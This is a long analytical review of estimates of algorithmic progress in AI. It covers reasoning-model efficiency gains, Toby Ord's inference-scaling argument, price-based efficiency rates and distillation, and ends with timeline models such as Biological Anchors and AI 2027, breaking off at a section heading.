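Reasoning models are hard to fit into a forecast that multiplies training compute by an efficiency factor. A FLOP of reinforcement learning and a FLOP of pre-training don't improve a model by the same amount, so two models with the same total training compute may differ in capability because their developers divided it differently between the two stages. Performance also depends on how long the model reasons. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet only once, but the model has several scores on the same mathematics test, one for each limit on reasoning length,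 and anyone who estimates its efficiency has to choose one of them.

### A tenfold gain on some benchmarks

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. They asked how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which probably started from GPT-4o and took less than 20% more training compute.

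One analysis plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of the ordinary model. For example, if the ordinary model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the curve reaches the reasoning model's score at 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 9×. The analysis found a gain of about this size for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

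Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other versions of o1 and o3. They also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic built the newer model from the older one. The estimates for the Claude models range from 1× to 100× and centre on about 10×, and the OpenAI estimates are similar.

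Ho and Berg think this gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. It is larger than the 7× that Ho's 2024 paper gives for the transformer, but much smaller than the MIT group's extrapolations, which reach several hundred× at 2023 levels of compute.

The 10× estimate could be too low. OpenAI's methods improved from one GPT model to the next, but the fitted curve attributes all of the performance gains to compute. It therefore rises too steeply and understates the compute needed to match o1. The pairings are also partly guesswork, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

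About 10% of the benchmarks on which Epoch AI could compare such pairs showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, where models guess where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg suggest that models are easier to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. But on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a larger model known for its writing. Most benchmark tasks are checkable, so these results probably overstate how widely reasoning helps in ordinary work.

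### Better reasoning or longer answers

With "extended thinking" turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning it on multiplies the length by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the two settings and attributed about half the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. They split the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10× would be about 3.2× from each.

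Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reanalysed their data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He pointed out that some of the half they attributed to training came from longer answers. To separate the two effects, he drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and extended it to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. At that length, the gap between the line and the older model's score is the gain from training.

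| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times the tokens and the cost. Ord notes that a straight-line trend can't continue near 0%, where the older model scored on Mock AIME. When he used an S-shaped curve instead, he still attributed most of the gain to longer answers.

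Ord's shares aren't directly comparable with Ho and Berg's half-and-half split, because he divides percentage points and they divide a logarithm of compute. Neither split shows what would happen without reinforcement learning. Ord agrees that the training taught the model to use such long answers, so most of the gain needed both the training and the longer answers. His figures show how much of the improvement users pay for each time they ask a question.

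### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

Ord made a broader argument two weeks later in *How well does RL scale* (2025). Partly because of press reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, he believes growth in pre-training has stalled. That leaves developers with two things to scale, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer.

Toby Ord compared the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning compute using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so it needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement, or 10,000× instead of 100×.

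Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more pre-training compute, which was roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, a developer would need 1,000,000 times more of it to get an improvement the size of one GPT generation.

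Reinforcement learning has still been a bargain, because developers started with so little of it. In this table, pre-training takes one unit of compute:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate o1 and o3. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggests that the model had reached the third row. From there, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten.

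Most further gains from compute would then have to come from longer answers. A company can spread the cost of training over more customers, but it has to pay for inference on every question, so that cost grows with use. Ord therefore expects growth in compute to contribute less to AI progress than it has so far, which would lengthen timelines. He expects appreciable slowing more from 2027 onward than in 2026.

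### Is the slope really that bad?

One commenter on *How well does RL scale* objected that reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. The commenter asked whether Grok 4 before reinforcement learning, given 100 times more inference compute, would match the finished model. Ord replied that enabling longer reasoning was the benefit he had described, and that users still have to pay for that reasoning. He conceded that he had gone too far in writing that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

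Another commenter found a gap in Ord's explanation for the poor returns. Ord's explanation is that a model in reinforcement learning may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pre-training it learns something from every token. But a constant disadvantage of this kind would only shift the scaling curve sideways, and the disadvantage would have to grow during training to flatten it.

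Compute per training step can grow if the answers get longer. During the training of DeepSeek's R1, answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. A developer who uses 100 times as much compute gets only 10 times as many steps, which halves the slope. Ord agreed that this could be part of the explanation.

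The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pre-training to get the same improvement, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. If the commenter is right, matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, compared with a million times more under Ord's figures. Capping the length of answers might reduce the disadvantage further.

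Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) objects mainly to Ord's data, because he read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The slope also depends on the training method, and in one study a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would reduce his 10,000× to 100×, the same as for inference. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it can't show what slope developers get today. But OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the cost, and Epoch AI thinks methods have probably improved a lot since.

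### How long inference stays expensive

Epoch AI accepts that newly possible tasks often need long reasoning and cost a lot at first, but it doubts that they stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or about 5× a year.

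Epoch AI estimates that the cost of having a model do a given task generally falls very roughly 5× to 10× a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that the fall may slow because very small models may never handle long tasks well. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall, since distilled models do especially well on them.

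A given capability gets cheaper over time, but Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of the next capability. If every new generation needs ten times more computation per question, a tenfold fall in cost only keeps the price per question the same. In the comments, he noted that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI. If a GPT-sized improvement takes 1,000 times more inference, they would have to pay $1,000 a day. Ord thinks most people would soon pay $10 at most. Developers could therefore increase inference tenfold once, and after that only as fast as efficiency improves, which he puts at about 3× a year.

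A commenter replied that people will pay much more for models that can finish longer tasks, and expected inference to remain cheaper than hiring a person. Ord was sceptical, though he accepted that some businesses might pay 100 or 1,000 times more for uses such as coding. His scepticism is the weakest part of his argument, because he reasons mostly from consumer subscriptions, and a company replacing a week of an engineer's work has a much larger budget.

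A more recent experiment also counts against the idea that models improve only by reasoning for longer. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers tested OpenAI's model on tasks it had to answer without a chain of thought. They estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough because it solved nearly all their tasks.

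Astra's result doesn't show that reinforcement learning scales well. Epoch AI had noted that progress on this kind of unwritten reasoning did not seem to come from reinforcement learning and might require larger models. If a larger model also explains Astra's result, the result is evidence that scaling pre-training still improves models, which contradicts a different part of Ord's argument.

### A temporary boost to time horizons

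If developers got one large gain from reinforcement learning while it still used little compute, forecasters could mistake that gain for a permanently faster rate of progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency otherwise improves 3× a year and reasoning adds a single tenfold gain. A forecaster who measures only the year of the tenfold gain gets 30×. The average over three years that include it is 6.5× a year, and over ten years it is 3.8×.

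In early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* applied this idea to METR's time horizons. METR had originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3× a year. Its updated trends for recent models implied a doubling every three to four months, or about 10× a year. The writer expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of compute. Even if growth then returned to the old pace, two years of faster growth would have left horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, or about two years ahead of it.

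The writer says developers got this progress essentially "for free", because their spending on compute had grown no faster than before. That reasonably describes training, but if Ord is right, users paid for much of the gain through longer answers.

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in METR's measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new set of tasks lowered its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. With no change in the models, that makes the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look 2.4 to 3.6 times larger, though the new estimates may well be better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress in METR's data accelerated by only 40% from October 2024, whereas the LessWrong writer said the rate had doubled.

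Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested that the boost may already have been fading. METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. One commenter thought this measure had risen quickly while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, then returned to its earlier growth rate after o3 in April 2025. The 50% measure showed no such slowdown. Another commenter cited a METR staff member who apparently suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

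Results on another benchmark also look more like a single jump. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a LessWrong writer estimated time horizons of 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 6.2 hours for o1-preview that September and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every five months up to June 2024, more than tripled in the next three months, and then doubled about every six and a half months. But this comparison uses only four models, and the estimates have wide error bars. The writer fits a single steady trend to all the data, doubling every 4.8 months.

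### What happened later in 2026

METR's time horizons can't show whether the predicted slowdown came. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length where METR has few or no tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

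The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no clear slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, in a fairly straight line. The best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. No model had beaten the June score by 1 September, when the trend line stood at about 165. Measured from December to that date, the rate falls to 10 points a year. GPT-6 Astra then took the lead within the month, so the summer gap was probably the wait for the next big release.

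This counts against a slowdown in the first half of 2026, but not against one in 2027. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning continued to produce gains, because developers were improving their data and probably increasing their compute as well.

Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models may overstate how much reasoning sped up progress. Reasoning models improved more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models, which gained 6 points a year, but the two trends cover mostly different periods, September 2024 to June 2026 for reasoning models and March 2023 to February 2025 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning trend also includes almost a year after GPT-4 in which the best score hardly moved. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning score rose 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6.

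Non-reasoning models were therefore already improving almost as fast as reasoning models have since. Epoch AI also dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before o1's release. If much of the acceleration came from something other than reinforcement learning, progress may not fall back to 6 points a year when reinforcement learning becomes expensive.

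## Falling prices as a measure of efficiency

Developers rarely publish how much compute a model uses, but they do publish prices. If a given benchmark score costs less to obtain each year, part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and part may come from companies accepting lower profit margins. Whatever is left over is a measure of efficiency:

yearly fall in price = fall in hardware cost × fall in margins × gain in efficiency

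The result is about the cost of answering questions with a finished model, whereas most of the estimates so far are about the cost of training one.

### What a benchmark costs to run

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) took token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, using the cheapest provider for each model. The team multiplied these prices by Epoch AI's records of how many tokens models used on GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, to get the cost of running each test. The GPQA sample was the largest, with 138 prices for 93 models, and the SWE-bench sample had only 21 prices for 19 models.

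For each benchmark, they then fitted

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ · performance + β₂ · time

where β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. Their main fit uses only the best-value models. It drops any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a sensible buyer would not choose it.

| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
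|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) |
| Best-value open models | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) | – |
| All models | 3.8× | 7.0× | 1.6× |
| All open models | 1.2× | 2.7× | – |

These are yearly falls in cost, with 90% intervals in brackets. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first row as a fall of 5× to 10× a year. The SWE-bench interval is wide enough to include no fall.

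### From the price fall to 3×

Anyone with the hardware can run an open model, so companies that host one can't charge much more than their costs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use the open models to remove the effect of competition. They take hardware costs to fall 30% a year, so hardware that cost $1 last year costs $0.70 now. The part of the fall that hardware can't explain is

GPQA Diamond: 4.602 × 0.7 = 3.22

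Mock AIME: 4.680 × 0.7 = 3.28

They attribute the remaining 3× or so a year to algorithms, defined broadly to include better data and distillation. The 90% intervals are 1.5× to 6.8× and 1.4× to 7.9×.

The exact size of the hardware adjustment makes little difference. The cited Epoch AI page gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3, whereas a 30% fall in cost is a factor of 1.43. Using 1.3 instead of 1.43 would raise the results to about 3.5× and 3.6×, and using Epoch AI's current figure of 1.49 would lower both to 3.1×.

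The choice of models matters much more. With all open models included, the GPQA price fell only 1.2× a year, less than hardware costs fell, which would suggest that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers of the other models were optimising for other things, such as speed or abilities that these benchmarks don't test. That is plausible, but their rule for best-value models admits a new model only if no earlier one beat it on both price and score. Choosing models this way probably exaggerates the trend, much as Scher's record lows do.

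Open models are also an imperfect control for profit margins, since the companies hosting them may have cut their own margins over the period. Comparing the first two rows of the table suggests that competition lowered prices by about 1.15× a year on GPQA but 2.5× on Mock AIME. The GPQA data show some direct sign of competition, since the price of scoring between 40% and 60% dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones. Epoch AI considered whether lower margins explained the falling prices in its own data but found no clear evidence that they did.

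Prices also depend on how quickly a provider responds. In a reply on LessWrong, Gundlach agreed that many providers optimize for speed, and said he hoped using the cheapest provider would reduce the problem.

The paper cites an experimental study of energy efficiency as support for its rate of 3× a year. The study found a 3.1× gain between 2023 and 2025 after accounting for hardware. If that is the total for two years, the annual gain is about 1.8×, which supports a lower rate than the paper's.

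### The best models cost more to run

The cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next percentage point of performance takes 100 times as much inference, a record score costs 10 times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

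To see how much of the progress came from higher spending, the researchers measured how fast scores rose with and without holding the cost of running the test fixed. Among the best-value models, holding cost fixed cut the rate of improvement by about half on GPQA, but by less than a fifth on Mock AIME and SWE-bench.

The Mock AIME result can be reconciled with Ord's analysis, which attributed 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on that benchmark to longer answers. Ord compared answers of equal length, while Gundlach and colleagues compared tests of equal cost. When tokens get cheaper, a model can write a much longer answer for the same money.

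The GPQA finding is also less certain than it looks, because holding cost fixed made no difference to the rate of improvement among the seven models that set new GPQA records. Seven models are too few to overturn the finding, but they are the most relevant to how fast the frontier moves.

### Price per token

Epoch AI had earlier found much faster falls by tracking the price per token. For six benchmarks, it used the scores of record-setting models as thresholds and tracked the cheapest model that reached each one over time. The price fell between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×. For example, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell about 40× a year.

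Some of these rates rest on very little data. The steepest line, which tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA, is fitted to just four models, all released between May and December 2024. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens, and seven months later Microsoft's Phi 4 cost $0.12, a 63-fold fall. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives a fall of roughly 900-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower rate. They count all the tokens a model uses, they leave out the period before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Epoch AI's checks count against the second reason. When it dropped all data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year, so prices fell more slowly in the earlier period.

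The first reason holds only in part. For the models Epoch AI checked, the cost of running a whole test fell nearly as fast as the price per token. In the case with the largest difference, the cost of the test fell 200× a year and the price per token fell 400×. But Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, which generate far more tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues included them.

The starting points probably matter as well, because each of Epoch AI's lines begins with a model that has just set a record, when that score is most expensive. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell much faster for high scores, by 31× a year in their top GPQA band and 1.7× in the lowest.

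### Price per completed task

A buyer who wants a finished piece of work pays

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

and reasoning models have pushed the two factors in opposite directions. In this invented example, the price per token falls fivefold while the cost of a task quadruples:

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | $10 | 1,000 | 1 cent |
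| Newer reasoning model | $2 | 20,000 | 4 cents |

If the older model could already do the task, the buyer doesn't need the long answer and can probably find a cheaper model that does it in 1,000 tokens. If the older model always failed, the task has no earlier price to compare with. The trend in the price of work therefore depends on which tasks and models an index includes.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices of the kind that statistical agencies use. The simplest type follows each model's own price over time, and by that measure prices per token fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, which this type of index misses. Zhu therefore also fitted

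log(price) = α + β · capability + month effect

so that the month effects follow the price of a fixed level of capability. This index fell about 40% a year, or 1.7×, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

That is far below 5× to 10×, partly because Zhu averages over all the models on sale instead of following the cheapest. But even the lowest price for a model at or above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 1.6× a year, and the lowest price for one in that month's top quarter fell 2.3×. Both thresholds are modest by mid-2026 standards, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell slowly at low scores.

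The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026. The 40% estimate also depends on the capability scale. Zhu found that six of the benchmarks linking older and newer models showed signs consistent with leaked test questions. Removing those benchmarks barely changed the models' ranking but changed the gaps between their scores, which lowered the estimated fall to 29% a year. Across Zhu's methods, the estimate ranges from 29% to 59% a year.

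The first version of the paper also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Zhu later withdrew that result, because the direction changes with the months and method:

| Months covered | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

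Every interval includes zero. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months.

In a newer estimate from Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) looked for the cheapest combination of model and reasoning length at each level of performance, and estimated that the cost has fallen about 13× a year since 2023. Zhu's series can't be used to test this estimate either, because Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options since April 2025. The best current range for the fall in the price of a fixed capability is therefore roughly 5× to 13× a year, with much slower falls for abilities that are already cheap.

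### Two different 3× rates

The 3× a year estimated from prices matches the much-cited 3× a year for pre-training, but the two rates measure different things. The pre-training rate is how fast the compute needed to train a model to a given loss fell each year, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023. The price-based rate is how fast the cost of getting a given benchmark score from a trained model fell each year in 2024 and 2025, after removing the effect of hardware.

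A developer can improve training efficiency without improving inference efficiency, and vice versa. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, but it uses only about a fiftieth as much compute per token. Reasoning can have the opposite effect. In Scher's comparison of two Qwen models, for example, the newer model took less compute to train but more to run.

The price-based rate also includes savings that don't reduce the number of operations. If a provider keeps its chips busier, its costs fall even though the model does the same arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues describe their result as a fall in the operations needed for a task, but price data alone can't establish that operations fell.

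The match therefore does not confirm the pre-training estimate, and multiplying the price-based 3× by the growth in training compute would not give effective compute. Inference efficiency instead affects how much work a given stock of chips can do with existing models.

### Whether distillation keeps paying

Steven Byrnes accepts the 3× figure for inference but rejects the usual claims about training. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he proposes distillation as the main explanation. As large models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and can reach scores that used to require a bigger model.

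A commenter objected that distillation gives a large gain only once, when developers first adopt it. In the commenter's view, small models then improve at the same pace as large ones unless the distillation method itself gets better. For example, the improvement from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, both small distilled models, is presumably about the same as the improvement between the corresponding Pro models.

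Byrnes answered with the example of a model of fixed size, say 50 billion parameters. He expects that distilling Claude Opus 4.5 into it would give a better result than distilling Claude Opus 3.5. If so, one developer might need 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score with the older teacher, while another might need only 40 billion with the newer one. The second model would use about 40% as much compute per token as the first, even though both developers used the same method.

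The commenter accepted that this would lower the cost of inference, and considered it mostly an improvement in data. They said that training on a teacher model's written reasoning might count as an algorithmic improvement instead.

Both were partly right. The advantage of a distilled model over an undistilled one of the same size may well be constant, as the commenter thought, but the cost of reaching a given score can still fall every year because the teacher models keep improving. They improve partly because developers train them with more compute. Some of the 3× would then be a delayed effect of growth in training compute, and that part would fade if the growth stopped.

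Nobody in the exchange had measurements, but Zhu's results are consistent with Byrnes's explanation. Small models account for most of the index's fall in September 2025, when GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini entered the data, and for nearly all of its fall in May, when GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini did. But in February, DeepSeek's R1, which is not a small model, contributed more than any other model.

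## Timeline models that use the estimates

A timeline model uses the growth of effective compute to predict when AI will reach some level of ability. In this illustrative example, an AI that can do a certain job needs a million times the effective compute of today's best model. The time to get there is

years needed = log(1,000,000) / log(compute growth × efficiency growth)

| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute growth a year | Years needed |
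|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 5.1 |
| 5× | 10× | 50× | 3.5 |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 7.7 |
| 2× | 10× | 20× | 4.6 |

The table assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate however fast compute grows. If efficiency growth slowed in proportion to compute growth, a drop in compute growth from 5× to 2× a year would also cut the efficiency gain from 3× to 1.6× a year. The 7.7 years in the third row would then become 11.8.

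A forecaster also has to decide how large the gap is. The best-known early model took its answer from biology.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She estimated when developers would be able to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a neural network that does as much. She assumed this requirement would fall as algorithms improved, and compared it with the compute a developer could afford as budgets rose and prices fell. In her median case, developers could afford enough compute by about 2050.

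Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. Some were based on the human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another was based on all the computation that animals' brains had done during evolution.

She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years, an efficiency gain of about 1.3× a year. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found a halving time of 16 months. An older study of progress in six fields suggested 13 to 36 months, according to her colleague Paul Christiano.

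Cotra slowed the rate because both studies covered narrow tasks with clear scores, which researchers could optimise for directly. No transformative model existed to optimise, so improvements would have to come from work on other systems, such as image classifiers, and might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

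### Alexander's diagnosis

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander asks why the Bio Anchors report got so much right but gave a forecast that now looks about twenty years too late. By 2026, most forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people can, ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra herself moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022.

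Alexander uses a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the assumptions in Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year. It grew 10.7× a year by Epoch AI's figures, with 3.6× from compute and 3× from efficiency. Both were close on spending and chip prices. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, but their largest error was in efficiency.

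Simple arithmetic supports Alexander's diagnosis. He puts the gap in the original model at about twelve orders of magnitude. If 1.3× of the expected 3.6× came from efficiency, compute supplied the other 2.8×. With constant growth from 2020, developers would close the gap in these years:

| Assumption | Effective compute growth a year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 3.6× | 2042 |
| AlexNet efficiency rate without Cotra's discount | 4.7× | 2038 |
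| Efficiency at 3× | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Efficiency at 3× and compute at 3.6× | 10.7× | 2032 |

Constant growth is a simplification that gives an earlier date than Cotra's own median, so only the differences between the rows matter. The first and last rows are ten years apart, and correcting efficiency alone removes nine of those years. About four of the nine come from Cotra's discount, and the rest come from the AlexNet rate itself.

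Using a yearly rate of 1.3× instead of 3× produces an error that compounds to a factor of about 4,300 over ten years. Errors in the anchors don't compound. Alexander says that if Cotra had kept only the most plausible brain-based anchor, the model's estimates would barely have changed.

His explanation for the error, that the AlexNet rate was low because AlexNet was an easy target, is less convincing. In Erdil and Besiroglu's image data, the halving time changed little between easy and moderately hard targets. Applying a rate for image classifiers to AI in general may have mattered more.

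The corrected figure is also uncertain. The date in the last row would be 2036 if efficiency improved 1.5× a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, and 2028 if it improved at Anson Ho's 10×. No one knows yet when AGI will arrive, so Alexander can only compare the report with current opinion. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it predicted AGI in 2030, which Alexander says matches the current mood. That match is weak confirmation because many current forecasters use the same figures.

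### Objections to the diagnosis

A LessWrong reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that Cotra's method was at fault, not just one input. Multiplying rough guesses can work well because some errors cancel. If five numbers are each wrong by about a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. This fails if one of the numbers has no connection to the question. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms, which the writer considers irrelevant to how humans evolved. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, but the writer doubts the other anchors too, because the same process produced them.

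This is a reasonable criticism of the anchors, but it doesn't show that efficiency was a minor error. A forecaster who estimated the requirement perfectly but assumed efficiency gains of 1.3× a year would still have predicted too late a date.

The writer also attributes much of the recent speed-up to reasoning models, noting that GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute. The writer sees reasoning as the kind of change that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of such forecasts, had said would upset Cotra's calculations. Alexander thinks the change was too small to explain much of an error measured over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply partly agreed with Alexander, arguing that longer reasoning would soon cost more than hiring people.

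The importance of this objection depends partly on which compute a forecaster counts. If they count only training compute, most of the benefit of reasoning will appear as better efficiency.

A commenter on Alexander's review suggested that social pressure had influenced Cotra's result, and that if she had used a higher efficiency rate, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander answered that she had few choices, since there was only one real study of the subject. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update had shortened her timelines through about five changes, none of which was simply a higher efficiency rate. The update shows that the model could have produced an earlier date in other ways, but it doesn't show that anyone steered it towards a later one.

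Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra's model was too confident because it treated the efficiency rate as a single number instead of a range. Alexander endorses this more practical criticism. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the current median forecast.

Later models still compare the compute required with the compute available. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* replaces the biological anchors with Epoch AI's own estimate of the compute required and lets users choose the rates for efficiency, investment and hardware.

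### How much efficiency does in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025 with a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do a research engineer's coding much faster and more cheaply than a person. One version of the forecast extended METR's time-horizon trend. The other estimated how long AI would take to go from high scores on existing benchmarks to doing the full job. In both versions, AI systems speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives.

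The model's code set the overall speed of progress as the average of two speeds, one for algorithms and one for compute. If AI tools tripled the speed of algorithmic progress while compute grew as usual, the overall speed would double, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The model therefore gave algorithms and compute equal weight at the start, but only algorithms could accelerate.

A critic on LessWrong argued that the forecast relied almost entirely on efficiency gains, because compute never accelerated in the model and the critic could see no other way for research to speed up progress. If so, the forecast depended on very fast efficiency gains, and the authors should have stated that prediction explicitly so that others could test it or bet on it.

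A defender replied that the basic forecast extended a trend that both compute and algorithms had contributed to. The defender guessed that removing the research speed-ups would delay the median only from about the start of 2029 to 2031, then ran the code and got March 2031. One of the authors asked whether the critic objected to the size of the effect or to the authors' explanation of it, and offered to clarify how much each input mattered.

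The result partly supports both sides. Most of the forecast did not depend on accelerating research, but two years is a large part of a forecast of less than four years. The forecasters later concluded that they had overestimated the effect of early automation.

In another exchange, *Comments on AI 2027*, a reader objected to the growth rates after 2028. By the reader's account, compute would grow 2.35× a year and algorithms would improve 1.5×, about half the earlier pace, and the reader found it implausible that even this would continue. The reply conceded that the rates were quick guesses but said changing them would have little effect on the median. That is plausible, because half the simulations had reached the milestone by about the start of 2029, so slower growth would mostly affect the later half.

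### Lifland's survey of the evidence

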